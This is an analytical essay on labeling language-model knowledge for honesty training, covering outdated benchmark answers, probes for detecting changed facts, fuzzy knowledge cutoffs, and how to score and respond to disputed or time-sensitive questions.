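The choice of reference answers can noticeably change a model's score on time-sensitive questions. On such questions in Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 37.0 percent with current answers and 23.9 percent with the benchmark's stored answers. Llama-2-7B, an older model, scored slightly higher with the stored answers, at 20.2 percent compared with 17.4 percent. Old references can therefore make an older model look better informed than it is and a newer model look less informed than it is. The effect on the whole benchmark is small, since a gain of 13 points on a tenth of the questions adds only 1.3 points to the overall score.

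Supplying a source passage can shift a model toward outdated answers. BoolQ comes with Wikipedia passages that are as old as its reference answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with current answers 4.4 points more often than with the reference answers when it didn't have the passages, but it agreed with the reference answers 14.9 points more often when it did.

### Why a model may give an old answer

A model can know the current answer and still give an old one. Developers usually train a model on text from many years. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that this mixture makes it hard for the model to distinguish what was true from what is true now. The texts give different answers to questions such as which country has the largest economy in Africa, and they may not mention the year.

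Suppose a company has had three chief executives, and 50, 30 and 20 percent of the sentences about the job name the first, second and third. The third, who holds the job now, has the smallest share because people have had the least time to write about them. If the model's answers follow these frequencies, their semantic entropy is 1.03, higher than a guess between two names can produce. Only 20 percent of the answers match an up-to-date reference, even though the model has learned all three names.

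Faro and colleagues trained six small models, each on text from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about a given year, they combined only the models trained on text from that year's period or earlier. On 10,063 multiple-choice questions about changing facts, the best combinations did about 3 percent better than ordinary models several times larger.

However, separating the text by period lowered average accuracy on eight general benchmarks to 49.6 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for a single model trained on all the text. The separation was also incomplete, because each page's date was when a program collected it, not when someone wrote it.

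In other cases, a model's answers barely vary because it nearly always gives the old one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on which province an old address now belongs to. It counted a model as knowing about the reform if the model gave the new province for at least half of the addresses when the question mentioned the reform.

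Twenty models passed this test. But when the question included no hint about time, 14 of the 20 answered with only the new province for at most 11 percent of the addresses. Starting the question with "as of" and a date after the reform raised some models to 100 percent. A builder who used only the plain question would have labeled most of these models as ignorant of a change they knew about.

Where the date appears in the prompt also matters. Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. All eight models in a closer comparison gave fewer such answers when the question itself began with "as of" and the date.

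Mentioning the reform is riskier than giving a date, because it suggests that the province has merged with another. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge test, went from 0 to 43 percent correct when the question mentioned the reform, but got no more than 8 percent right with a date alone. Even a date led two of the models that knew about the reform to give a new province for places whose province hadn't changed. A builder who adds dates should therefore include some unchanged facts as a check.

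The wording of the addresses explains part of the result, because the old province can be a reasonable answer to a question that names an abolished district. When Phan and Nguyen used the new names of local areas instead, two of the Claude models usually gave the new province first. But a DeepSeek model still gave only the old province for 82 percent of the names that had also existed before the reform.

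Such a strong preference for old answers may be limited to recent changes, about which little text exists. Phan and Nguyen summarize Hossain and colleagues' 2026 study of office-holders between 2010 and 2024. In only 4.1 to 10.3 percent of the changes studied, four base models scored an older holder above a newer one they could still recall. Adding a date restored the newer holder in 61 to 81 percent of these cases.

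### Finding the questions that need a date

SituatedQA, from 2021, showed that the correct answer to a question can depend on when and where someone asks it. FreshQA, from 2023, groups 600 questions by how quickly their answers change. Faro and colleagues note that GPT-4 correctly answered only 14 percent of the questions whose answers change fast.

Pletenev and colleagues built a larger collection, EverGreenQA, to train a program that recognizes such questions. Trained linguists labeled each of its 4,757 questions, which cover seven languages, as evergreen or time-sensitive. The real questions came from users of a chat assistant, and most were time-sensitive, so the researchers added 1,449 synthetic evergreen questions to balance the set. Facts that have changed are therefore likely to cause far more wrong labels on users' questions than on TriviaQA.

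The resulting classifier needs only the text of the question. It reached an F1 score of 0.906, averaged over the two classes and weighted by size. The best of 12 general language models scored 0.875 and random guessing 0.637. A model's uncertainty about its answer was a much weaker predictor of time-sensitivity, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35.

Knowing that a question is time-sensitive doesn't show whether a model can answer it. Pletenev and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They used five uncertainty measures to predict which answers were correct, then added the classifier's score to each measure. AUROC rose in 17 of the 30 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in six.

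The largest gain was on SQuAD, where one measure improved from 0.56 to 0.70. On Natural Questions, no measure improved and three got worse. The classifier's score alone was no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. This makes sense, because a model may not know an evergreen fact and may know one that changes every year. With only 500 questions per dataset, many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

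The classifier is more useful for deciding which questions need a date or a fresh reference answer. A simpler option is to discard these questions, as Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) did in *Shared Doubt* before labeling answers as correct or incorrect. That avoids the wrong labels, but the resulting honesty data would lack a kind of question that users often ask.

### Can a model's activations show that a fact has changed?

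In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model's activations can help to tell if a time-sensitive fact has changed since the model's cutoff. They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and organizations held a position. The facts concern heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies.

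The researchers wrote 3,511 questions, each about a year between 2010 and 2026 in which only one person or organization held the position. They compared each model's answers with the full dated history and defined five main categories. The examples come from Llama-2-7B, for which they used a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | What the model answers | Example |
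|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder for the year in the question | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A wrong holder, whose term ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba instead of Sharp |
| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf instead of Shapiro |
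| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić instead of Jelavić |

The difference between stale-recall and obsolete-current answers is important for knowledge labeling. Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania at Llama-2's cutoff, so that answer was as up to date as the model's training allowed. Tuchel had already left Paris Saint-Germain by then, so the model either failed to learn a change it could have learned or returned an older answer.

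Most of Llama-2's wrong answers about changed facts weren't outdated. It gave 165 obsolete-current answers, 190 stale ones and 864 confabulations. Some of the confabulations may be correct names that the matching program failed to recognize, or names of people missing from Wikidata. Even so, a builder who treated every mismatch on a changed fact as outdated knowledge would miss many cases where the model didn't know the answer.

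Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's training cutoff, using the model's activations at the start of its answer. They tested the probe on facts left out of the probe's training data. Across six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. Eleven existing methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56, with semantic entropy at 0.54.

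The comparison favors the drift probe, because the researchers trained it for this task and the other methods target different things. It still shows that a low-confidence answer and an outdated one are different problems. A model can be unsure about an obscure coach whether or not the team has replaced that coach, and it can be confident in an outdated answer. When the researchers flagged the 20 percent of answers with the highest entropy, they missed 55 percent of the stale-recall answers. Nearly a third of stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

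The drift probe's signal also overlaps little with the signals for correctness and uncertainty. The researchers trained separate probes for correctness and uncertainty, removed the directions those probes used from the activations, and retrained the drift probe on what remained. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

However, the model may never have known the old fact. The drift label depends only on the recorded history and the cutoff, so it stays the same whether a model answers "Wolf" or invents a name. The researchers therefore trained a second probe to distinguish stale recall from confabulation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This distinction is closer to what a knowledge label requires, but some samples were very small. One Qwen model gave only 18 stale-recall answers.

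### What can the drift probe detect?

Training data can't describe events that happened after it was collected. If the cutoff is right, the probe must be using information that was available earlier, such as how often a position changes hands or when a term is due to end, rather than a memory of the change.

The probe could also use the year in the question. A fact counts as changed if the holder in that year took over after the cutoff, so questions about years before the cutoff always count as unchanged. When Elbadry and colleagues included all years, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. Their main result, 0.80 to 0.93, comes from training and testing only on years after the cutoff.

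This control doesn't completely remove the effect of the year, because a position is more likely to have a new holder three years after the cutoff than one year after it. In another test on five models, the researchers deleted the words about time from the questions. The average AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.881, so the probe doesn't depend mainly on dates in the questions.

To test the effect of frequent changes, they calculated a volatility score without using the model at all:

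*s* = 1 − exp[−ρ(*t* − *c*)]

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff, *t* is the time in the question and *c* is the cutoff. If a team changed coaches four times in the 12 years before the cutoff, ρ is one third, and the score two years after the cutoff is 0.49. If a company changed owners once in the 20 years before the cutoff, the score two years after it is 0.10.

The volatility score had an AUROC of 0.709, better than any of the confidence-based methods, while the probe scored 0.905 on the same questions. The gap was smaller when the researchers scored the four types of position separately and averaged the results (0.743 for volatility and 0.882 for the probe). About 8 percent of the questions concerned positions with no recorded change before the cutoff. The volatility score can't rank these questions, but the probe still reached 0.777 on them.

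So the probe detects more than the rate of past changes, but it is unclear what else. It worked better on facts that a large public text collection often mentions alongside dates. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. The model may have learned about upcoming elections, contracts near their end or rumors of a sale. Knowledge from after the stated cutoff could also contribute.

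The researchers argue that the signal reflects what a particular model knows. They asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model's probe is trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. A program given only the questions could learn from the same labels that a question about 2024 is risky for one model and safe for another. Training such a program would be a good way to measure how much the activations add.

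The probe is best understood as a forecast of which facts have changed. In a simulation that used each method to choose a fifth of the questions to look up, the probe caught 63 percent of the outdated facts, compared with 49 percent for the volatility score, 45 percent for the entropy of the first token and 20 percent for a random choice. The probe's average AUROC was 0.821 on types of position absent from its training. A builder doesn't need a forecast for questions with dated histories, but the probe could help choose which of the others to look up first.

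### The cutoff is only approximate

Deciding whether a fact has drifted requires a cutoff date, but a model's knowledge usually fades over several months. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FinCutBench* with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They plotted a model's accuracy by month and fitted a line that stays high, then declines, then stays low.

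| Model | Developer's stated knowledge cutoff | Decline begins | Low level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | January 2025 | February 2025 |

The stated date can therefore fall in the middle of the decline or at its end. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the stated date and the end of the decline are both June 2026, but accuracy had been falling since October 2025. The end of the decline also varies by subject. Haiku's accuracy reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements and in June on industries and supply chains.

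Developers can also mean different things by a cutoff. Anthropic gives two for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data. Several of the open models in the study have no stated cutoff.

A builder can allow for this uncertainty by treating the cutoff as a range and discarding facts that changed within it. Elbadry and colleagues tested this on a larger set with 18 types of position. With a range of 12 months on either side of the stated date, 70.9 percent of the training facts kept a clear label. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840.

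How much a model seems to know about recent months also depends on whether it can decline to answer. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra 1,800 questions about January to September 2026. The model's stated cutoff was April 30 of that year. When it had to choose one of four options, it was right 53.8 percent of the time. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4 percent of the time and was right on 98.4 percent of the questions it did answer.

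If the model had guessed at random whenever it didn't know, a score of 53.8 percent would mean it knew about 38 percent of the answers. That estimate may be too high, because the model could sometimes rule out unlikely options, but it is about ten times the share of questions that the model answered rather than saying "I don't know." A builder who took every "I don't know" as ignorance would probably miss much of the model's recent knowledge, though counting every correct choice as knowledge would include many lucky guesses.

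### Scoring answers against a dated history

A better procedure is to replace the single reference answer with a list of every correct answer and the dates when it was valid. For the Olympics question, the list gives Beijing from February 2018 to February 2022, Milan until February 2026 and the French Alps after that. The builder can then score a model in four steps.

1. Estimate the range of months in which the model's knowledge fades.
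2. Choose a date before that range and include it in the question, as in "As of June 2023, which city will host the next Winter Olympics?"
3. Sample several answers and compare each with the answer that was valid on that date.
4. Calculate the share correct and apply the threshold τ as usual.

The rest of the history helps to interpret the answers that don't match.

| The answer matches | What it means |
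|---|---|
| The answer valid on the date in the question | The model knows the fact, even if it has changed since |
| An answer that expired before that date | The model knows an earlier fact, but this is not evidence that it knows the one in the question |
| An answer that became valid after that date but before the model's knowledge faded | The model may know the newer fact and be ignoring the date, so the builder should ask again with the later date |
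| An answer that became valid during or after the fade | The result is unclear, because the model may have newer data, know of a planned change or be guessing |
| No answer in the history | The model doesn't know, provided that the history is complete and the builder has checked for other names |

The same history can correct labels from questions without a date. An answer that was valid at the cutoff counts as knowledge. This rule covers Elbadry and colleagues' stable-correct and obsolete-current categories when the question is about the present. If the answer was already out of date by then, the builder should repeat the question with a date before calling the model ignorant, because a model may know the newer answer and not give it by default, as in the case of the Vietnamese provinces.

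The builder should record whether a model knows a fact separately from whether the fact has since changed. The knowledge label depends only on whether the model knows the fact, but a change in the fact affects what the model should say about it today.

Dated histories are easiest to get for facts that someone already keeps in a database. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from tables with start and end dates, so updating a table also updates the answers. A language model translates the database queries into ordinary questions, and 91.5 percent of its translations were accurate.

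They also score the dates in a model's explanation. On average, models gave a wrong date alongside a correct answer 21.7 percent of the time. A builder who wants answers to include when the information was valid would need to check those dates separately.

Reference answers for facts that change continuously need a tolerance as well as a date. One HotpotQA question asks for the population of a city, and the answer has risen from 7.2 to 7.4 million since the dataset appeared. Exact matching would treat the two figures as different facts, although either may be close enough for the label.

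The procedure can change a label considerably. Suppose a model's knowledge begins to fade in early 2024. When asked where the next Winter Olympics will be held, with no date given, it answers "Milan" six times and "Beijing" four times. Its share correct is 0.4 against the stored reference, "Beijing", and zero against the correct answer in December 2026. If it answers "Milan" all ten times when the question specifies June 2023, its share correct is 1.0, and the earlier variation came from the missing date. If it still answers "Beijing" four times, it hasn't reliably learned that the host changed.

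## What does it mean to know the answer to a disputed question?

Adding a date to the Winter Olympics question gives it one correct answer to score against. A disputed question has no agreed answer even with a date, so a builder has to decide what counts as knowing the answer.

### Four kinds of dispute

Reliable sources sometimes conflict on a fact. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the NatConfQA dataset, gives the example "What climate degree change is caused by greenhouse gases?" One answer is 0.45°C and another is 0.8°C. *WikiContradict* (2024) has 253 cases in which Wikipedia passages contradict each other, and it stores two answers to each question. Such disputes usually have a right answer, which better evidence could reveal.

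In other cases, the evidence doesn't yet settle the question, and sources may agree that it doesn't. One example, from the Known-Unknown Questions dataset in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023), is "Is there a physics theory that can explain everything?" Nobody knows the answer, but a physicist knows a great deal about the candidate theories.

People may also disagree because they use a word differently. *MILLSTONE*, a benchmark of contentious issues (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), includes the question of whether golf is a sport. Two people can agree about everything that happens on a golf course and still answer differently because they mean different things by "sport".

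Finally, people can dispute a question because they hold different values. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) uses the example "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" People who agree on all the medical and legal facts can still disagree about this. A model can know the arguments, the laws and public opinion, but there may be no further answer for it to know.

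Many disputes involve both facts and values. Whether employers should require vaccination, another issue in *MILLSTONE*, depends on evidence about vaccines and on views about personal freedom.

### Disputes that are really ambiguities

"Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" can be a question about whether "Dark Ages" is a name for the period, or about whether the period was one of ignorance and decline. *We must know. We will know* (2010), which discusses the history of science, uses the term for the whole period between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance, but adds that scholars now tend to avoid it because it has negative connotations and is inaccurate for some parts of the Middle Ages. One can consistently answer "yes" to the question about the name and "no" to the question about decline. A model that says "yes" six times and "no" four times may therefore be switching between two readings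 rather than two opinions.

A builder can check this by asking about each reading separately, as with the Giants. Few people would dispute that "Dark Ages" has been used as a name for the period, and hardly anyone would claim that learning vanished everywhere in Western Europe for all of it, since Alfonso X of Castile employed Jewish, Muslim and Christian scholars at his court. The dispute is over whether the decline justifies the name.

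The greenhouse gas question may also be partly ambiguous, because it doesn't specify a period. Nachshoni and colleagues treat the two figures as incompatible, but both could be right if they cover different periods.

Specifying a definition of "sport" would also remove most of the disagreement about whether golf is one. But someone who asks about the Giants has one team in mind and can say which, while people who argue about golf disagree about which definition is right.

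### Do models' answers vary more on disputed questions?

The study by Moore and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives evidence that they do. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, some controversial and some not, and measured how much a model's answers changed between related questions on the same topic. The score is 0 if the answers never change and about 0.46 if they switch completely between support and opposition.

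The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Overall, it was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17 percent more consistent on uncontroversial topics. People showed a similar pattern. Their average score on controversial American topics was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3. Inconsistent answers needn't reflect ignorance, because someone can object to euthanasia on moral grounds without wanting it banned.

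Before its training as a chat assistant, the base version of Llama 3 scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights. Much of the contrast between the two topics therefore appeared during later training and does not simply reflect conflicts in the text that the model learned from.

The pattern is weaker for disputed facts. For *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects for words that one editor had changed and another had restored. They turned these into 694 questions with two possible answers each. Average semantic entropy was higher for these questions than for questions about facts that don't change in Llama-2 (18.97 against 17.71) and Mistral (12.42 against 11.49), but slightly lower in Qwen2 (10.40 against 10.43). These figures are on a different scale from the one used so far. Some of the questions may not reflect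 real disputes, since the annotators who reviewed them often disagreed.

A model can also consistently take the same side of a dispute. Triedman and Shmatikov had models choose between two positions on issues that are contentious in the United States. In 38.6 percent of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95 percent of the answers favored one side. So consistent answers don't show that a question is undisputed.

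The models often changed their answers when the prompt included arguments for one position. Iterative prompting could count such a change as a sign of ignorance, although a model that gives weight to a good argument may know the subject well.

### Datasets that count disputes as unknown

For Known-Unknown Questions, crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions that they believed had no definitive answer. The dataset sorts them into six categories.

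| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | How do you describe happiness? | 19.7% |
| Future unknown | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? | 19.2% |
| Ambiguous | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | 16.8% |
| Counterfactual | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? | 16.5% |
| False assumption | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? | 15.1% |
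| Unsolved problem | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | 12.7% |

About a third of the set consists of controversial questions and unsolved problems, the categories closest to disputed questions. Some individual labels are wrong, but even a correctly labeled question may not be disputed, because the "controversial" category includes any subjective question whose answer depends on the person.

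Amayuelas and colleagues added a similar number of answerable questions and trained Llama-2 models to answer those and to respond to the others by saying that the answer may be unknown and why. The 13-billion-parameter chat model's F1 score for telling the two kinds apart rose from 0.545 to 0.788, but the trained models answered slightly fewer of the answerable questions correctly.

Benchmarks of honesty often score disputed questions in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include ones without a scientific consensus, such as how the universe began. In *BEHONEST*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) merged SelfAware with another collection and described the resulting 7,648 questions as "guaranteed to be unanswerable by the models". One is whether we are alone in the universe. A model's score is the share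 of questions it refuses without being told to, and scores ranged from 21.8 percent for ChatGPT to 50.0 percent for Mistral-7B. A model that explained the evidence for and against alien life could therefore score lower than one that declined to answer.

This practice continues. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to abstain, uses the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions to measure how well a model avoids unreliable answers when its knowledge is insufficient.

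### Datasets that expect an account of the disagreement

Other researchers expect a good answer to describe the dispute. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,941 debatable questions, each with several partial answers that represent different perspectives. Responses are scored on whether they acknowledge that the question is debatable and, separately, on how fully they cover the perspectives. The 12 models tested were generally good at recognizing a debate but differed considerably in how much of it they covered. A response that says "this is debated" is therefore not proof that the model knows the debate.

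NatConfQA tests whether a model can identify exactly which answers conflict. For example, a model asked about the effects of aspartame should distinguish the effects that sources agree on from those they dispute, such as a higher risk of cancer. Nachshoni and colleagues built the dataset in five steps.

1. They took claims from two fact-checking collections, one on climate and one on health, and kept those with at least one supporting and one refuting sentence.
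2. They retrieved the full passage around each sentence.
3. Two annotators confirmed that the evidence conflicted, wrote an open question about it and listed the answers that the evidence supported.
4. The annotators marked each pair of answers as conflicting or compatible.
5. Where possible, they also turned each answer into a yes-or-no question.

They repeated the process with claims that had no refuting evidence. This produced 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. Each question had an average of 5.6 passages. A reviewer who checked 40 of the questions accepted 93 percent of the answers and 92 percent of the conflicting pairs.

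The researchers gave eight models the questions and passages, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to point out any conflicts. The table gives the percentage of conflicting answer pairs that each model identified.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to point out conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 62.2 |
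| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 65.4 |

Most of the conflicts the models did report were real. The models had more trouble with questions that had both conflicting and compatible answers, where the instruction raised the average only from 46.0 to 53.3 percent.

An annotator examined 160 responses to the ordinary prompt from four of the models and found errors in half. In 42 percent of the faulty responses, the model chose one answer and did not mention the conflict. In another 17 percent, it blended the answers into a vaguer one, for instance by averaging two numbers, and in 13 percent it invented information to reconcile them. Only 5 percent failed to answer the question.

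The effect of the instruction is the most useful result for knowledge labeling, because a model that gives one side by default may be able to describe the conflict when asked, much as some models gave Vietnam's new provinces only when the question included a date. However, the prompts included the passages, so the scores measure how well the models read and report conflicting sources. To find out what a model has learned, a builder would have to ask without the passages.

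### Neutral as an author, partisan as a judge

A model's apparent neutrality also depends on the task. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) compiled about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two possible stances. Five models answered the questions, with "debatable" or a similar reply as an explicit option. The models then judged two short arguments for opposite stances, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. In a third test, the judge first read a three-round debate between two copies of a model.

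The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's responses that were neutral. It also includes a test in which GPT-4o answered freely, without a neutral option.

| Type of question | Answering, neutral option | Answering, no neutral option | Judging two arguments | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problems | 79.8 | 31.0 | 1.6 | 27.4 |
| Conflicting evidence on the web | 85.0 | 31.0 | 2.7 | 34.5 |
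| Public controversies | 94.0 | 78.0 | 18.3 | 28.0 |
| Personal taste | 97.0 | 89.0 | 22.3 | 62.5 |

The judging results don't prove that GPT-4o held a view on each question, because it may have preferred the better-written argument. But the judges tended to favor "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections.

Neutral verdicts don't show much either. When the researchers replaced the arguments with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o often gave both the same score, but only because it rated both as poor answers.

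This matters for labeling because many builders use a second model to check answers, and on a disputed question that model may mark one defensible position correct and another wrong. The models in this study are old, so a builder would need to test whether a newer model has the same tendency.

### Unknown, known or left out?

A builder can label a disputed question "unknown" because nobody has the answer, label it "known" if the model can describe the dispute, or leave it out of knowledge labeling.

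The argument for "unknown" is strongest when the evidence is missing. Nobody knows whether parallel universes exist, so a model that answers only "yes" overstates what it knows. But this reasoning applies to every model, so one that can explain the main theories would get the same label as one that has never encountered them.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes a related criticism of SelfAware, which is that telling its types of question apart mainly requires reading comprehension. A model has to identify the kind of question, not assess its own knowledge. Labeling disputed questions "unknown" also merges "nobody knows" with "I don't know", and Ren and colleagues found that models already confuse the two.

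One way to avoid this problem is to label the question "known" if the model can state the main positions and their support, because the label then depends on the model. What counts as support varies with the dispute. For the golf question, it is the competing definitions of "sport"; for euthanasia, the main moral arguments; and for the greenhouse gas question, what each source measured and reported.

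Scoring has to be strict, because a model can often argue for a position without knowing much about the real debate. When Radharapu and colleagues had models write arguments for both stances, the judges' scores for the two sides differed by an average of only 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. Two plausible arguments are therefore weak evidence of knowledge. A scorer should check particulars, such as which evidence each side relies on, and should fail a reply that says only that people disagree. This requires a reference that lists the positions and their support, which takes far more work than storing one answer.

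Leaving disputed questions out takes less work and avoids false labels. Chen and colleagues excluded contentious questions from their work. Exclusion makes sense when a builder can't write a good reference, or when a question asks only about taste, such as whether a cat is a better pet than a dog. But the builder must first find the disputed questions, which repeated sampling can't do reliably. Excluding them also leaves a gap in the honesty data, as discarding time-sensitive questions does. None of these studies tested how a model trained on data with this gap would respond to a disputed question.

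It is therefore best to test the model's knowledge of the dispute when a good reference exists, and to leave the question out otherwise. If the model fails the test, the right label is "unknown". The support for this rule is indirect, because DebateQA and NatConfQA evaluate answers rather than label knowledge.

### The problem of false balance

Requiring a model to state the main positions could teach it to present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. *MODS* (2025) describes a system for summarizing debates and defines a debatable question as one with "equally-valid" yes and no perspectives in the documents it summarizes. It aims for a summary that favors neither side. Equal treatment suits "Is law school worth it?" but would mislead readers about a question on which nearly all experts agree.

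Datasets can contain disputed questions by accident. Radharapu and colleagues' collection includes "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?", and they acknowledge that people may disagree about whether it belongs there. In NatConfQA, a claim counts as conflicting if even one sentence refutes it, however many support it. Each answer in that dataset has between 1 and 17 pieces of evidence behind it.

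Knowing about a dispute includes knowing how lopsided it is, which answers this objection. A model should fail the test if it describes historians as evenly divided over Adam and Eve, or if it presents an open scientific question as settled. The reference therefore needs to include how much support each position has and among whom, since historians and the general public may be divided very differently.

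That information can be hard to get. Counting documents is a poor method, because a popular mistake can appear on many websites. Surveys of experts and formal reviews of the evidence are better, but they don't exist for every subject, and people sometimes dispute the balance of opinion. If there is no good evidence, the builder can leave out this part of the test, which is safer than assuming an even split. On questions of value, a model can know what share of people hold a view, but that share doesn't show which view is right.

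### A label for one disputed question

Suppose a builder rewords the question about the Middle Ages to ask whether learning in Western Europe declined enough after the fall of Rome to justify the name "Dark Ages". The three parts of the reference here come from *We must know. We will know*, but a real reference would need the work of specialist historians.

- One position is that the name fits, because scientific knowledge almost disappeared from Western Europe.
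- The other is that the name misleads, because scholarship flourished in some places, including Alfonso X's court.
- Current scholars tend to avoid the name.

The builder asks each of two models ten times for a one-word answer, then ten times for an account of the debate. The counts in the table are invented, and the threshold τ is 0.7. For comparison, the table includes the label the standard procedure would give if the stored answer were "no".

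| What the builder records | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stance in the one-word answers | Yes 6, no 4 | No 10 |
| Standard label | Unknown (0.4) | Known (1.0) |
| Accounts that state both positions | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Accounts with correct support for both | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Accounts that describe scholarly opinion correctly | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Accounts that do all three | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
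| Knowledge of the dispute | Known (0.7) | Unknown (0) |

The standard procedure mislabels both models. It would train Model A to deny knowledge of a debate it can describe, and would reward Model B for a confident answer that it has little knowledge to support.

The stance has its own row and doesn't affect the label. If further training led Model A to answer "no" every time, its knowledge of the dispute would stay the same. The separate counts also show what a model is missing. A model that states both positions well but describes scholars as evenly divided is missing one fact, while Model B is missing most of the debate.

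If a second model does the scoring, the builder should have it check whether each account includes the items in the reference, without asking it which side argues better. The developer's rules for contested topics partly determine whether the trained model should then reveal a stance, and the builder can apply those rules without changing the knowledge label.

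## What should the model be taught to say on these questions?

If a question is ambiguous, outdated or disputed, a builder has to choose a response for the honesty data or leave the question out. The knowledge label isn't enough to make this choice. For example, a model that knows the playoff history of both Giants teams has no reason to say it doesn't know, but a year without the team's name would still be a poor answer.

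| Option | Example | What the model learns about itself | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | The Giants question doesn't appear in the data | Nothing | Whatever the rest of the training happens to produce |
| Rewrite it | "As of June 2023, when did the New York Giants football team last reach the playoffs?" | Whether it knows this reading | Help with clear questions but not with vague ones |
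| Mark it "I don't know" | "I don't know" | That it lacks a fact, which may be false | No wrong answer, but no reason and no next step |
| Ask for clarification | "Do you mean the football team or the baseball team?" | That the wording leaves a choice open | A delay, then an answer if the model has one |
| Answer each reading | One season for each team | Which readings it knows, if the target omits the others | The answer, plus some that the user didn't want |
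| Give a dated answer | "As of June 2023, the next host was Milan" | That its knowledge has an end date | An answer that the user can check for changes |
| Describe the dispute | The case for and against the name "Dark Ages" | Whether it knows the debate | The reasons on each side |

Dropping a question is the safest choice when nobody can write a good reference answer for it. Rewriting a vague question is more useful for measuring knowledge than for replacing the original. The builder can use clear versions to test which readings the model can answer, then write a response to the vague version that fits the result. If the training data includes only the clear versions, the model won't be trained on the vague questions that users send.

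### One marker for a vague question and a missing fact

The developers of K2-Horizon chose the "I don't know" option for questions that depend on an unstated source or date. They start with passages from openly licensed public sources and record where and when they collected each one. A language model writes six questions per passage, each with a short answer and a supporting quotation. Automatic filters reject questions that rely on missing context or give away the answer, and the pipeline rewrites a rejected question up to twice. Another check confirms that the passage supports the answer.

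Some questions pass all these checks although their answers hold only for one product, version, jurisdiction or moment. To catch them, a language model reviews each question with its answer, evidence and source details, and either keeps the answer or replaces it with the marker IDK, short for "I don't know". It uses the marker for questions about the calories in a product and for undated questions about current statistics or policies. It keeps the answers to questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts. The relabeled questions stay in the dataset, and the developers store the original answers and the review results as metadata.

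In the last step, a model attempts each question four times, with a prompt that lets it abstain if it needs more information. The developers keep only the attempts that end in a fully correct answer or an abstention.

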